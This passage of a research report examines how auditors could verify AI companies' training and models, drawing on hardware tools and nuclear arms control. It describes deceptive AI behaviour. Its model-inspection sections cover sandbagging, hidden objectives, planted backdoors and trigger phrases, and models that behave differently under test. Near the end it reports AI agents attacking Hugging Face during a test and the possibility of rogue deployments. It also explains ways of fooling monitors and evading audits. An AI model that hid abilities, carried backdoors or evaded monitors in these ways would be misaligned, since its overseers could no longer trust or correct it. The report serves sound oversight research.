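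Attestation and logging work better together. If the auditor knows from attestation that the approved program is writing the log, someone would have to deceive that program or defeat the chip to create a false entry, rather than just type a different number.

### When the suspect owns the chips

Chip makers offer these tools mainly to customers who rent computers from a cloud provider and don't want the provider to see their data. The customer's work runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine, and attestation lets the customer confirm this remotely.

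Designers of such systems therefore assume that an opponent can't compromise the chip. *TrustMee* (2026), a system for checking attestation reports, assumes that the cloud provider may control the server's operating system and network but can't make the chip sign a false report. *PAL\*M* (2026), which extends attestation to properties of AI models, likewise takes Nvidia's H100 hardware as trustworthy. These assumptions suit a cloud provider that would lose its customers if they caught it taking servers apart.

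An AI company that is hiding a training run has a strong motive to tamper with the hardware. If it owns the building and the chips, its engineers can work on a machine for months without any customer or landlord seeing them. A developer that rents its chips would need the provider's help to do this, which gives auditors one more party to question.

Researchers with physical access to the machines have already defeated current products of this kind. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia doesn't claim that its version, Confidential Computing, resists sophisticated physical tampering. Intel and AMD also exclude some physical attacks from what their products are meant to protect against. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that such protections were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

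Scale is another limit. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's early version covered a single server, while frontier training runs use thousands. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes scale as the central limitation, but it relies on an older source for this. Nvidia has indicated that it will extend the coverage.

These weaknesses matter less when the company has to tamper with more machines. At eight chips to a server, a hidden run on 2,000 chips would require defeating the protections on 250 servers. Petrie and Aarne think current tools may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack them. They think the tools are probably not good enough against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access. Their argument about domestic regulation is more convincing for large runs than for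 small ones. The thirteenth run could fit on 13 servers, which a few trusted engineers might be able to tamper with. Someone who extracted a chip's private key could also sign false reports on another computer. Scher and Thiergart describe this as the main security problem for chips that report their own location.

Attestation also shifts the auditor's trust from the developer to the chip maker, which is a problem when they are the same company. Google designs its own AI chips, so an auditor who checked the chips' signatures against Google's certificates would rely on Google for evidence about itself. An outside party would have to control or closely watch how Google issues the signing keys.

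### FlexHEGs

Auditors could instead attach their own equipment to the chips. A FlexHEG uses a small computer called the guarantee processor to monitor an AI chip and check its work against agreed rules. A sealed enclosure surrounds both the processor and the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how the device erases its secret keys if someone tries to open the enclosure, after which it can no longer sign anything.

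In the strongest design that Petrie and Aarne discuss, all data entering or leaving the chip has to pass through the guarantee processor, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the chip's reports about its own activity. They suggest building the guarantee processor into the network card, which already sits on that path and which datacentre operators can replace. Amazon, for example, puts its own network cards into some of Nvidia's systems.

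The company and the auditor still have to trust the guarantee processor, but it is much simpler than an AI chip, and its designers could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Experts could then scan randomly chosen devices and compare them with the published design. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and go by the majority when they disagree.

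The company has its own reason to be wary, because some versions could also switch off its chips. Baker and colleagues warn that verification tools could concentrate power and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEGs would displace older chips in frontier development between 3.7 and 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work on them. Adding devices to existing chips would be quicker, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. But an added device is easier to separate from the chip than a built-in one, and someone could divert chips before inspectors fit the devices.

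The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power use, far short of the full design. They wanted FlexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expects to publish its first design profile in late 2026 and to support proof-of-concept systems after that, so the 2027 target looks very hard to meet.

### Recording the traffic at the edge of the datacentre

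Another proposal leaves the chips alone and monitors the cables that connect the building to the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues would put a device on every cable to compute fingerprints of all the data going in and out. The device would send only the fingerprints to the auditor, and the company would keep the data. Later, the auditor would pick some fingerprints, and the company would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared jobs produced it.

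The device is designed for two parties who distrust each other, and it doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. The auditor's equipment computes the fingerprints, and a passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the company a copy of everything that goes to the auditor. The company can therefore confirm that its secrets aren't leaving with the fingerprints. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

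The fingerprints show what left the building, not what the chips computed, so a company could train a model in secret and use it only inside the datacentre. It could also hide information in the answers that its public models send to customers. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, a datacentre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. A 10-gigabyte add-on to an existing model would take about half an hour. They expect the leak would shrink if companies made their models' answers exactly repeatable, since the secure facility could then detect smaller changes.

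The scheme also assumes that the monitored cables are the only way data can leave. The auditor would need other safeguards against a hidden radio link or an engineer carrying data out on a USB stick.

Auditors could add the device to an existing datacentre without modifying any chips, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. So far they have only simulated part of the system in software, at speeds far below those of a real datacentre connection.

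### Sensors that the company can't touch

The measurements of electrical current described earlier don't depend on what the AI chip reports, because the auditor owns the sensor. Kimpson's test used a probe clamped around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. He assumed that the operator controlled all the software but couldn't touch the probe. In a datacentre that belongs to the suspect, the auditor would need seals, cameras or regular visits to protect the probe from tampering.

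The auditor also has to know whether the monitor is working. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, which are obvious, from silent ones. When he left a permitted kind of work out of the recordings entirely, the monitor raised alarms whenever that work ran. When he used idle periods to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the recordings used to define normal activity, the threshold rose too high. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden training episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work.

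Kimpson exposed that second mistake by giving the monitor periods of ordinary training, which it should have flagged. It flagged only 0.17 per cent of them, compared with 100 per cent when set up correctly. But this test doesn't catch every fault. When he mixed a little training into the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor still flagged nearly all ordinary training but missed one disguised run completely. Auditors should therefore test the monitor with work that resembles what a cheating company might run.

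An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. A forgotten experiment would trigger it as readily as a forbidden training run, so inspectors would have to investigate every alarm. In a small check, a monitor that relied on recordings from a single day also flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work when it was done on other days.

Monitors that learn from examples of training have a different weakness, which is that disguised training can fool them. Kimpson describes a 2026 study by Gargiulo and Kulp, whose classifier distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy on kinds of model it hadn't seen. Against one disguise, it caught only 48 to 88 per cent of cases. Adding a second test raised this to at least 98 per cent. In another 2026 study, by Rahman and Tajdari, a similar disguise cut detection from 98 per cent to 43 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari used readings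 from the chip itself, so an auditor would also have to trust that nobody had altered the readings.

All of this can work with existing chips, but Kimpson used a model with only 168 million weights and didn't test one sensor on several chips at once.

### Sealed enclosures

A tamper-evident seal shows whether someone has opened the enclosure, while a tamper-responsive one makes the device erase its keys or disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident seals sufficient if auditors only want to verify past work and can inspect the machines. Inspectors could seal existing chips and monitor them with cameras, as they do with nuclear material.

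Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a datacentre's chips without anyone noticing. Their argument doesn't cover a run as small as the thirteenth.

Tamper-responsive enclosures already protect small devices that store cryptographic keys. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM device, and it was unclear whether they would withstand a government's experts. AI chips produce much more heat, so engineers can't simply put them in the same enclosures. A start-up called TamperSec is working on enclosures for AI hardware, and Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research problem.

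Technicians have to break seals to replace faulty parts, so a broken seal isn't always a sign of tampering. If a single seal covers a whole rack, a minor repair exposes every chip in it. Sealing each chip separately limits this exposure but gives inspectors many more seals to check. With either approach, the auditor would want someone present when technicians open an enclosure, since a repair could easily be used to hide tampering.

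### Destroying chips to inspect them

Seals and attestation don't help if someone altered the chip's design, changed the chip during manufacture or swapped a part before delivery. The auditor can look for such changes by choosing chips at random and sending them to a laboratory, which takes them apart and compares their circuits with the design. This destroys the chips, so auditors can only test a sample.

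As with re-running jobs, a sample of 300 chips would almost certainly include an altered one if 1 per cent of the fleet were altered, but would miss all 100 altered chips in a fleet of 100,000 about three times in four. At 30,000 dollars a chip, the sample would cost 9 million dollars. Auditors could save money by using chips that had already failed, but the company would then have some influence over the sample.

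The laboratory also needs something reliable to compare the chips with. If the chip maker is part of the deception, its design files may contain the same hidden feature as the chips, so comparing the two would not reveal it. Automatically checking whether a scanned chip matches its design is still an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available ways of checking chips, concludes that no single technique provides sufficient protection, and recommends combining several.

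### Software with a mathematical proof

Brundage and colleagues want AAL-4's tracking software to be formally verified. Testing checks a program only on the cases someone tries, while a proof covers every case in the specification, so a company can't exploit a rare bug in the logging program to skip an entry.

The proof would not fix a gap in the specification. If the specification only requires the program to log every job that the company's scheduling system starts, the program can meet it and still miss a job that an engineer starts by logging in to a server directly. The proof also applies only to the published program, so the auditor needs attestation to know that the company's machines are running that program.

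Researchers needed about 20 person-years, including time spent building tools, to formally verify seL4, the roughly 8,700-line core of a small operating system. A frontier company's training software is far larger and changes constantly, so engineers would realistically verify only the small part that keeps the records. Petrie and Aarne report that some security code on the small control processors inside Nvidia's chips already appears to be formally verified.

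### What each tool takes on trust

| Tool | Who has to trust whom | Can auditors use it with existing chips? | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The auditor trusts the chip maker, and trusts that nobody has extracted the keys | Yes, if the chips have the feature | On sale, but not built for a suspect who owns the chips |
| Tamper-evident log | The auditor trusts whatever writes the entries; outside readers trust whoever keeps the digest | Yes | Established technique; tools for AI training in development |
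| FlexHEG | Both sides trust a small open device and its enclosure | Some versions | Power-measuring prototype; full design not built |
| Traffic fingerprints | Neither side trusts the other's processors; the auditor trusts that no other link exists | Yes | Published design and partial simulation, 2026 |
| Power sensor | The auditor trusts their own sensor and the recordings of permitted work | Yes | Tests on single chips, 2026 |
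| Sealed enclosure | The auditor trusts the seal and whoever watches the repairs | Seals and cameras, yes; tamper-responsive boxes need new designs | On sale for small devices, not proven for AI servers |
| Destructive testing | Both sides trust the laboratory; the auditor trusts the reference design | Yes, on a sample | Techniques exist; automatic comparison unsolved |
| Formally verified software | Everyone trusts the specification and the tools that check the proof | Yes, with attestation | Proven on small programs |

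Suppose all of these tools worked at a company where inspectors had counted 100,000 chips. If the company used 100 of those chips for the thirteenth run, it would leave an entry in a log it can't rewrite, a gap in the chips' reports, or a broken seal. It might therefore look for 100 chips that the inspectors had never counted, or log the run openly as routine safety training. In the second case, the auditor would have the resulting model and a genuine record of the run, but would still have to find out what the model had learned to do.

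## Whether inspecting a model can reveal what its developer hid

Suppose the company logged the thirteenth run as routine safety training, so the auditor has the resulting model and its weights. If the run removed the model's refusals for all users, the auditor can find out by asking a few dangerous questions. But a developer who expects an audit could train the model to answer such questions only when the user types a certain phrase, and an auditor who doesn't know the phrase would see the model refuse.

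An auditor with the weights can run the model without its filters, where the company can't watch. They can read its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and change them to see how the answer changes. They can also train it further. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-3 auditors to study the internals of the company's models extensively. To test such methods, researchers have planted hidden traits in models and challenged others to find them.

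### Searching for a planted trait

In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue the secret aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the aim investigated the model. The three teams with the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Because the successful teams had both, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed. A dishonest developer would have to hand over the weights of any model it declared, but it could leave the most revealing files out of the training data.

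A contest like this is hard to repeat, because the teams know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could investigate many models many times. They planted 14 traits in an open model, including a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They made four versions of the model with each trait, 56 in total, and trained every version not to admit to its trait. The agent could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the trait and succeeded if any was right.

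With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without using the audited model's internals. It had a second AI model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

Tools that read or changed the activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained most strongly against admitting their traits, the agent's success rate was almost four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. One tool pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, and overall success fell to 22.3 per cent. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions.

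Some of these failures came from the agent rather than the tools. In one case, the hidden trait was faking solutions to impossible programming tasks. A tool that reads activations pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model or a human expert might have made better use of the same evidence. An auditor who used Claude to examine Anthropic would also be relying on the audited company's product.

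Repeating the investigation would help less than the averages suggest. The agent's average success rate on the hardest group of models was 22 per cent. If every attempt had that chance independently, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 92 per cent. But the failures clustered on particular traits, and more attempts do little for a trait that the agent hardly ever finds. With chat alone, it found an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17.

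The benchmark also gave the auditor advantages it wouldn't have in a real audit. Every model had a planted trait, so the agent knew there was something to find, and the benchmark didn't measure how often it would wrongly flag a model without one. Sheshadri and colleagues add that traits planted through brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop throughout a model's training.

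Questioning a model can completely miss a narrow trait. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden loyalty to a particular party. Five standard black-box techniques found it in none of the models, even after the auditors learned the condition that activated it. Detection rose modestly, and only when they also knew whom the model favoured. An employee who could name that party would therefore have helped the auditors more than any of the techniques did. The experiment used fairly small models and didn't test what auditors could have learned from the weights.

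*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) suggests one reason why reading activations is not enough. In its experiments, auditors tried to extract a fact that a model had learned to keep secret. Information from the model's internals improved their results, but when they asked about the secret directly, they did better by writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret in its calculations, and then its activations hold no trace of the secret. An auditor looking for the trigger phrase would face the same problem, because the response to the phrase is in the weights but may not show in the activations until someone types the phrase.

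### Deliberate underperformance

Many safety rules depend on tests of what a model can do. If a model scores low on a test of hacking ability, for example, its developer may release it with fewer safeguards. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals its true abilities, whether or not its developer trained it to.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran with researchers from two other organisations. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. To cause false alarms, the red team also gave odd habits, such as switching languages, to three of the five, including one that underperformed. A blue team of the same size had to identify which models were underperforming on purpose. It had the models' weights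 and a weaker model that it knew to be clean. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was underperforming.

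| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on most of the tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Hid nothing | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Hid nothing | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Hid nothing | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified one model correctly. It called Cedar the only model fit for release and was suspicious of all the others. Cedar's wrong answers looked just like a weaker model's. The team suspected Maple and Baobab partly because of their odd habits. Yew had no odd habits, but it was a small model that the red team had padded to look larger. The probes pointed to deception in one of the two underperforming models, but they also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

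In the second phase the team classified two models correctly, still fewer than it could expect from tossing a coin. Its successes came from training the models. Cedar's score on a test jumped after the team trained it on a single correct answer from that test. The same method would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew, but the team ran out of time. But training on one correct answer also raised the scores of some clean models, so a jump doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for recovering a model's full ability before testing it, whether or not anyone can show that it was sandbagging.

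To uncover a hidden ability this way, an auditor needs permission to train the model, which chat access alone doesn't provide. The auditor also needs a correct answer for the same kind of task, because training on other tasks didn't reliably work. Correct answers are easy to get for exam questions, but if the auditor fears that the model can do something dangerous that no human has done, there is no correct answer to train it on.

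An AAL-3 auditor would have years rather than weeks, but also many more models to inspect. The blue team spent up to 240 hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, auditing a company with 200 models would take about 9,600 hours, more than five years of work for one person, and the result would be no better than the blue team's. Automation could cut the hours, though *AuditBench* suggests it wouldn't yet improve the accuracy.

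The contest was harder than a typical audit because the red team trained its models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might, so the models didn't have to work out a plan in reasoning text that the auditors could read. It may have been easier because the rules forbade training a model specifically to defeat detectors that read its internals, which a dishonest developer could do. Models that underperform because of a planted trigger may also be easier to restore to full ability than models that do so for reasons of their own. With one blue team and so few models, the contest can't provide a reliable detection rate.

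### A backdoor that no test can find

These experiments show what present methods miss. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether any method could be good enough. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows its key control what a model does. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could secretly sell customers small changes to their applications, such as a different last digit in the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

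They prove two main results, which differ in what the auditor can see.

The first covers black-box access and applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject". The builder makes the model behave differently from the original only on inputs that carry a digital signature made with the builder's private key. Without the key, finding even one such input is computationally infeasible. If guessing a valid signature is as hard as guessing a 128-digit binary number, an auditor who had tried a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding one.

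This proof assumes only that digital signatures are secure. AAL-4 auditors make the same assumption when they accept signed reports from chips, so they can't reject the theorem without also rejecting much of their own evidence.

The second result is stronger because it holds even when the auditor also sees the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest builder can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one that learns from randomly chosen features of the data and a neural network with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe. For the first kind of model, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which some newer encryption methods also rely on.

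Today's language models are much larger, have many layers and learn in a different way, so the white-box proof doesn't cover them. The black-box proof is more general, but it was written for classifiers and doesn't guarantee that the backdoor would stay hidden from someone who can examine the weights. An auditor with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. White-box access therefore gives auditors some advantage, because the 2022 proofs show that detection is infeasible for any classifier without it, but only for simple models with it. This doesn't show that auditors can find a backdoor in a language model, and the experiments suggest that they would often miss a well-hidden one.

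The paper also considers ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Training the model a little more might damage the mechanism, but the signature-based backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to each input works only if the defender knows roughly how much the backdoor changes an input. The builder can also plan around the noise.

Checking the training itself would be more reliable, but the auditor would have to supply the random numbers, or generate them jointly with the developer, before training began. In the white-box construction, the developer follows the declared training method on the declared data and tampers only with the randomness. A proof that training ran correctly from a declared starting point would therefore pass even if the developer had chosen that starting point dishonestly. Even with trusted random numbers, the check would work better for a standard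 training method than for a frontier company's, since the company also chooses the method and the data.

### Whether customers get the audited model

Inspecting a model is of little use if the company gives customers a different one. From AAL-2 upwards, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop statistical signatures, which are patterns in the inspected model's answers that they can compare with the deployed model's.

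In the simplest version, the auditor sends both models the same questions many times. If the audited model answers "yes" to a question 70 per cent of the time and the deployed model 65 per cent, the auditor needs about 1,100 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Collecting them costs little, but the test compares only the questions the auditor thought to ask. A deployed model that differs from the audited one only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase would pass.

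*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes another signature, based on the scores a model gives to possible next words. These scores always lie on a many-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the weights in the model's last layers. If the deployed model's scores lie on the audited model's ellipse, the two share those layers.

To forge the signature, an outsider would have to reconstruct the ellipse. The number of queries this takes grows with the cube of the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent each piece of text. For a width of 4,096, common in fairly small models, the cube is about 69 billion. However, *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) points out that the 2025 results establish only that the ellipse is hard to reconstruct, while the difficulty of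 faking outputs remains speculation.

The developer has the weights, so it doesn't need to reconstruct anything. It could also retrain the rest of the model without changing the last layers, which would keep the ellipse the same. The signature is therefore more useful for catching an outsider who passes off another model as the developer's than for catching deception by the developer.

The 2026 paper proposes a signature based on the order in which a model ranks possible next words. Any change to the weights alters it completely, and forging it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution. Ordinary fingerprints are designed to survive small changes, so they can miss a small but dangerous one. This signature would reveal that change, but it also changes with every harmless update, and the auditor needs the new weights each time to work out what the signature should be.

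Nobody seems to have published error rates for these signatures in an audit where the company is trying to cheat. Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year for each model checked hourly. Brundage and colleagues say the limits of such techniques need more rigorous study. They add that there has been little research on whether auditors could detect other changes from outside, such as new filters or new standing instructions to the model. This matters because a company could keep the audited weights but switch off the filter that made the system safe.

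Auditors also have to take their samples as ordinary customers, or the company can send them the approved model instead of the one customers get. But the ellipse check needs word scores, which companies often withhold from customers. If only the company's staff use a model, the auditor can't sample it as a customer and would have to rely on attestation from the chips that run it.

### When the AI system is the deceiver

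An AI system could mislead its auditors without its developer's knowledge. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought there were "at least a few months" before AI systems could scheme against an audit in very sophisticated ways. They cited METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model.

In the evaluation behind that estimate, METR found no sign of sandbagging in the model's reasoning text and thought it unlikely that the model could mislead its evaluators significantly without leaving evidence, but it called its own evidence weak. Part of the case rested on assurances from OpenAI, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities or directly trained it to hide bad intentions in its reasoning text. METR accepted these assurances without verifying them, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.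 If OpenAI had been dishonest, METR's conclusion about the model might have been wrong. An AAL-3 auditor could check such assurances against the training records.

METR left sabotage of the developer's own work out of that evaluation, partly because a convincing assessment might have needed much closer cooperation with the company. It had closer cooperation in early 2026, when it reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

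According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. METR assessed what the agents could do, and starting such a deployment is easier than hiding it from a determined auditor. Still, the finding came within months of the January estimate, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test instead of simply taking the test.

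A scheming model may be easier to catch than a trait planted by a developer, since the model may have to work out its plan in reasoning text that auditors can read. An honest developer will also help by opening its training records and letting auditors retrain the model. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that reasons about its situation might adapt to the auditor's methods, which their models with planted traits couldn't do. They also note that frontier models can already behave differently when they detect a test. To counter this, auditors can make tests look like ordinary use, for example by replaying real tasks from the company's logs.

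## What treaty-grade verification means and how it protects secrets

An auditor who can read a company's logs, weights and training code has a better chance of catching deception, but also holds secrets that would be valuable to a rival or a thief. Arms control inspectors have faced the same conflict for decades. Brundage and colleagues borrow the standard for AAL-4 from arms control, and say such an audit provides "treaty-grade" confirmation of a company's risk profile.

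### Detecting a violation in time to respond

According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined "effective verification" in the 1980s to mean that the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This is a more modest aim than making cheating impossible, which arms treaties don't usually promise.

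Nitze was negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors could count the Soviet missiles, watch their destruction, return to the old bases at short notice and monitor the plant that had assembled the SS-20, the main Soviet missile of this class.

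In a speech that December, which appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union could still hide a missile. He argued that it would gain little, because it couldn't test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of guaranteeing that no missiles were hidden, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on American soil.

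US officials disagreed about how much the Soviet Union might be hiding. It declared 650 SS-20s, and the secretary of state accepted the number. According to a newspaper report in the same CIA file, some people in the Pentagon thought the treaty would let the Soviet Union keep a substantial secret force.

James Baker, who became secretary of state in 1989, added that verifiers should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations. This matters for AI audits because a company can lower a model's refusal rate by one point a month, or spread a hidden training run over several audit periods, without committing a significant violation in any one period.

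How much undetected cheating is tolerable depends on what the agreement limits. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* points out that a modest margin of error might have been tolerable when each side had 30,000 warheads, but the margin has to be very small when the aim is to stop a country from getting any nuclear weapons. A ban on a dangerous AI ability is closer to the second case, since a company that secretly trains one such model can copy it as often as it likes.

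AAL-4 requires auditors to detect violations before they can cause significant harm. This resembles Nitze's standard because it sets a deadline rather than promising certainty, but Nitze's standard also requires a response. If the American government caught the Soviet Union cheating, it could build more missiles, whereas an auditor can only withdraw a certificate and tell others. If auditors take five days to find a secret project and a regulator takes three weeks to stop it, the audit is of little use against a project that finishes in two weeks. AAL-4's deadline therefore has to allow for the time others need to act.

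The INF Treaty also shows what can happen when inspections stop. They ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided, and The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017), the State Department declared Russia in violation over a banned cruise missile in its 2014 report and the next three. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

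### How nuclear inspectors learned to look for undeclared work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. It has set a number for a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. It has also set timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should notice if that amount goes missing. The goals depend on how much work the material still needs before it could go into a weapon.

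| Material | Significant quantity | Traditional timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Critics consider some of these goals too generous. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, less than the 8 kilograms the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still be too late. Accounting also becomes less useful as plants grow. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error can reach 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. An auditor who can't account for 2 per cent of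 a large company's chip time has the same problem.

For about twenty years, the IAEA mainly checked whether states had declared their nuclear material correctly. Inspectors weighed and sampled the material, sealed containers and installed cameras. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors had been visiting regularly. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that Iraq had also hidden the extent of its programme from American intelligence and had come very close to getting a bomb. An AI auditor who checks only the training logs a developer provides could likewise miss a run the developer has hidden.

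The agency soon showed that it could find gaps in a declaration. In 1992 North Korea said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors took samples from its equipment and waste, and the chemistry indicated several occasions, though it couldn't show how much plutonium was missing. When the inspectors asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

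In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement for states. States that adopt it must also declare uranium mines, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also take samples at undeclared places. The protocol is meant to let the agency judge whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

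More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but a state can refuse it or stop applying it. Iran applied it from late 2003 to early 2006, and again from 2016 until February 2021.

The agency's record against secret programmes is mixed. South Korea, while preparing its first declarations under the protocol in 2004, disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium four years earlier. But an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Libya hid its programme from inspectors until it gave it up in 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Syria built what the agency later said was very likely a reactor, and inspectors learned of it only after Israel bombed the site in 2007.

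Iran, Libya and Syria didn't have the protocol in force when they hid these projects, so the failures are better evidence about the older system than the newer one. Nobody knows how many programmes the newer system has missed. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. A private auditor of an AI company can't count on such help, which is one reason AAL-4 would probably need governments to take part.

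### Where the comparison with AI fails

Auditors can count chips the way nuclear inspectors count fuel rods, but they can't count copies of a model. If someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, inspectors can find the shortfall months later. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so there is no shortfall to find.

Nitze's argument about hidden missiles doesn't apply to AI either. He thought a hidden missile was of little use because an army would have to test it in the open and train troops to fire it. An AI company can train and test a secret model in one building, then use it there for research or hacking.

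A significant quantity of plutonium stays roughly the same for decades because it depends on physics, but the computing power needed to train a dangerous model falls as methods improve. Baker and colleagues think it's probably not viable to prevent a fixed level of AI capability indefinitely. They suggest using verification to monitor the most advanced systems instead, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

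It's also easier to tell a weapons programme from a power station than to tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military ones without giving up the civilian ones. With uranium, inspectors can measure enrichment, and few civilian uses need material close to weapons grade. AI companies train helpful and harmful models on the same chips, often with the same code. Unless the two leave different traces in the hardware, the auditor has to look at the data and the finished model, which companies most want to protect.

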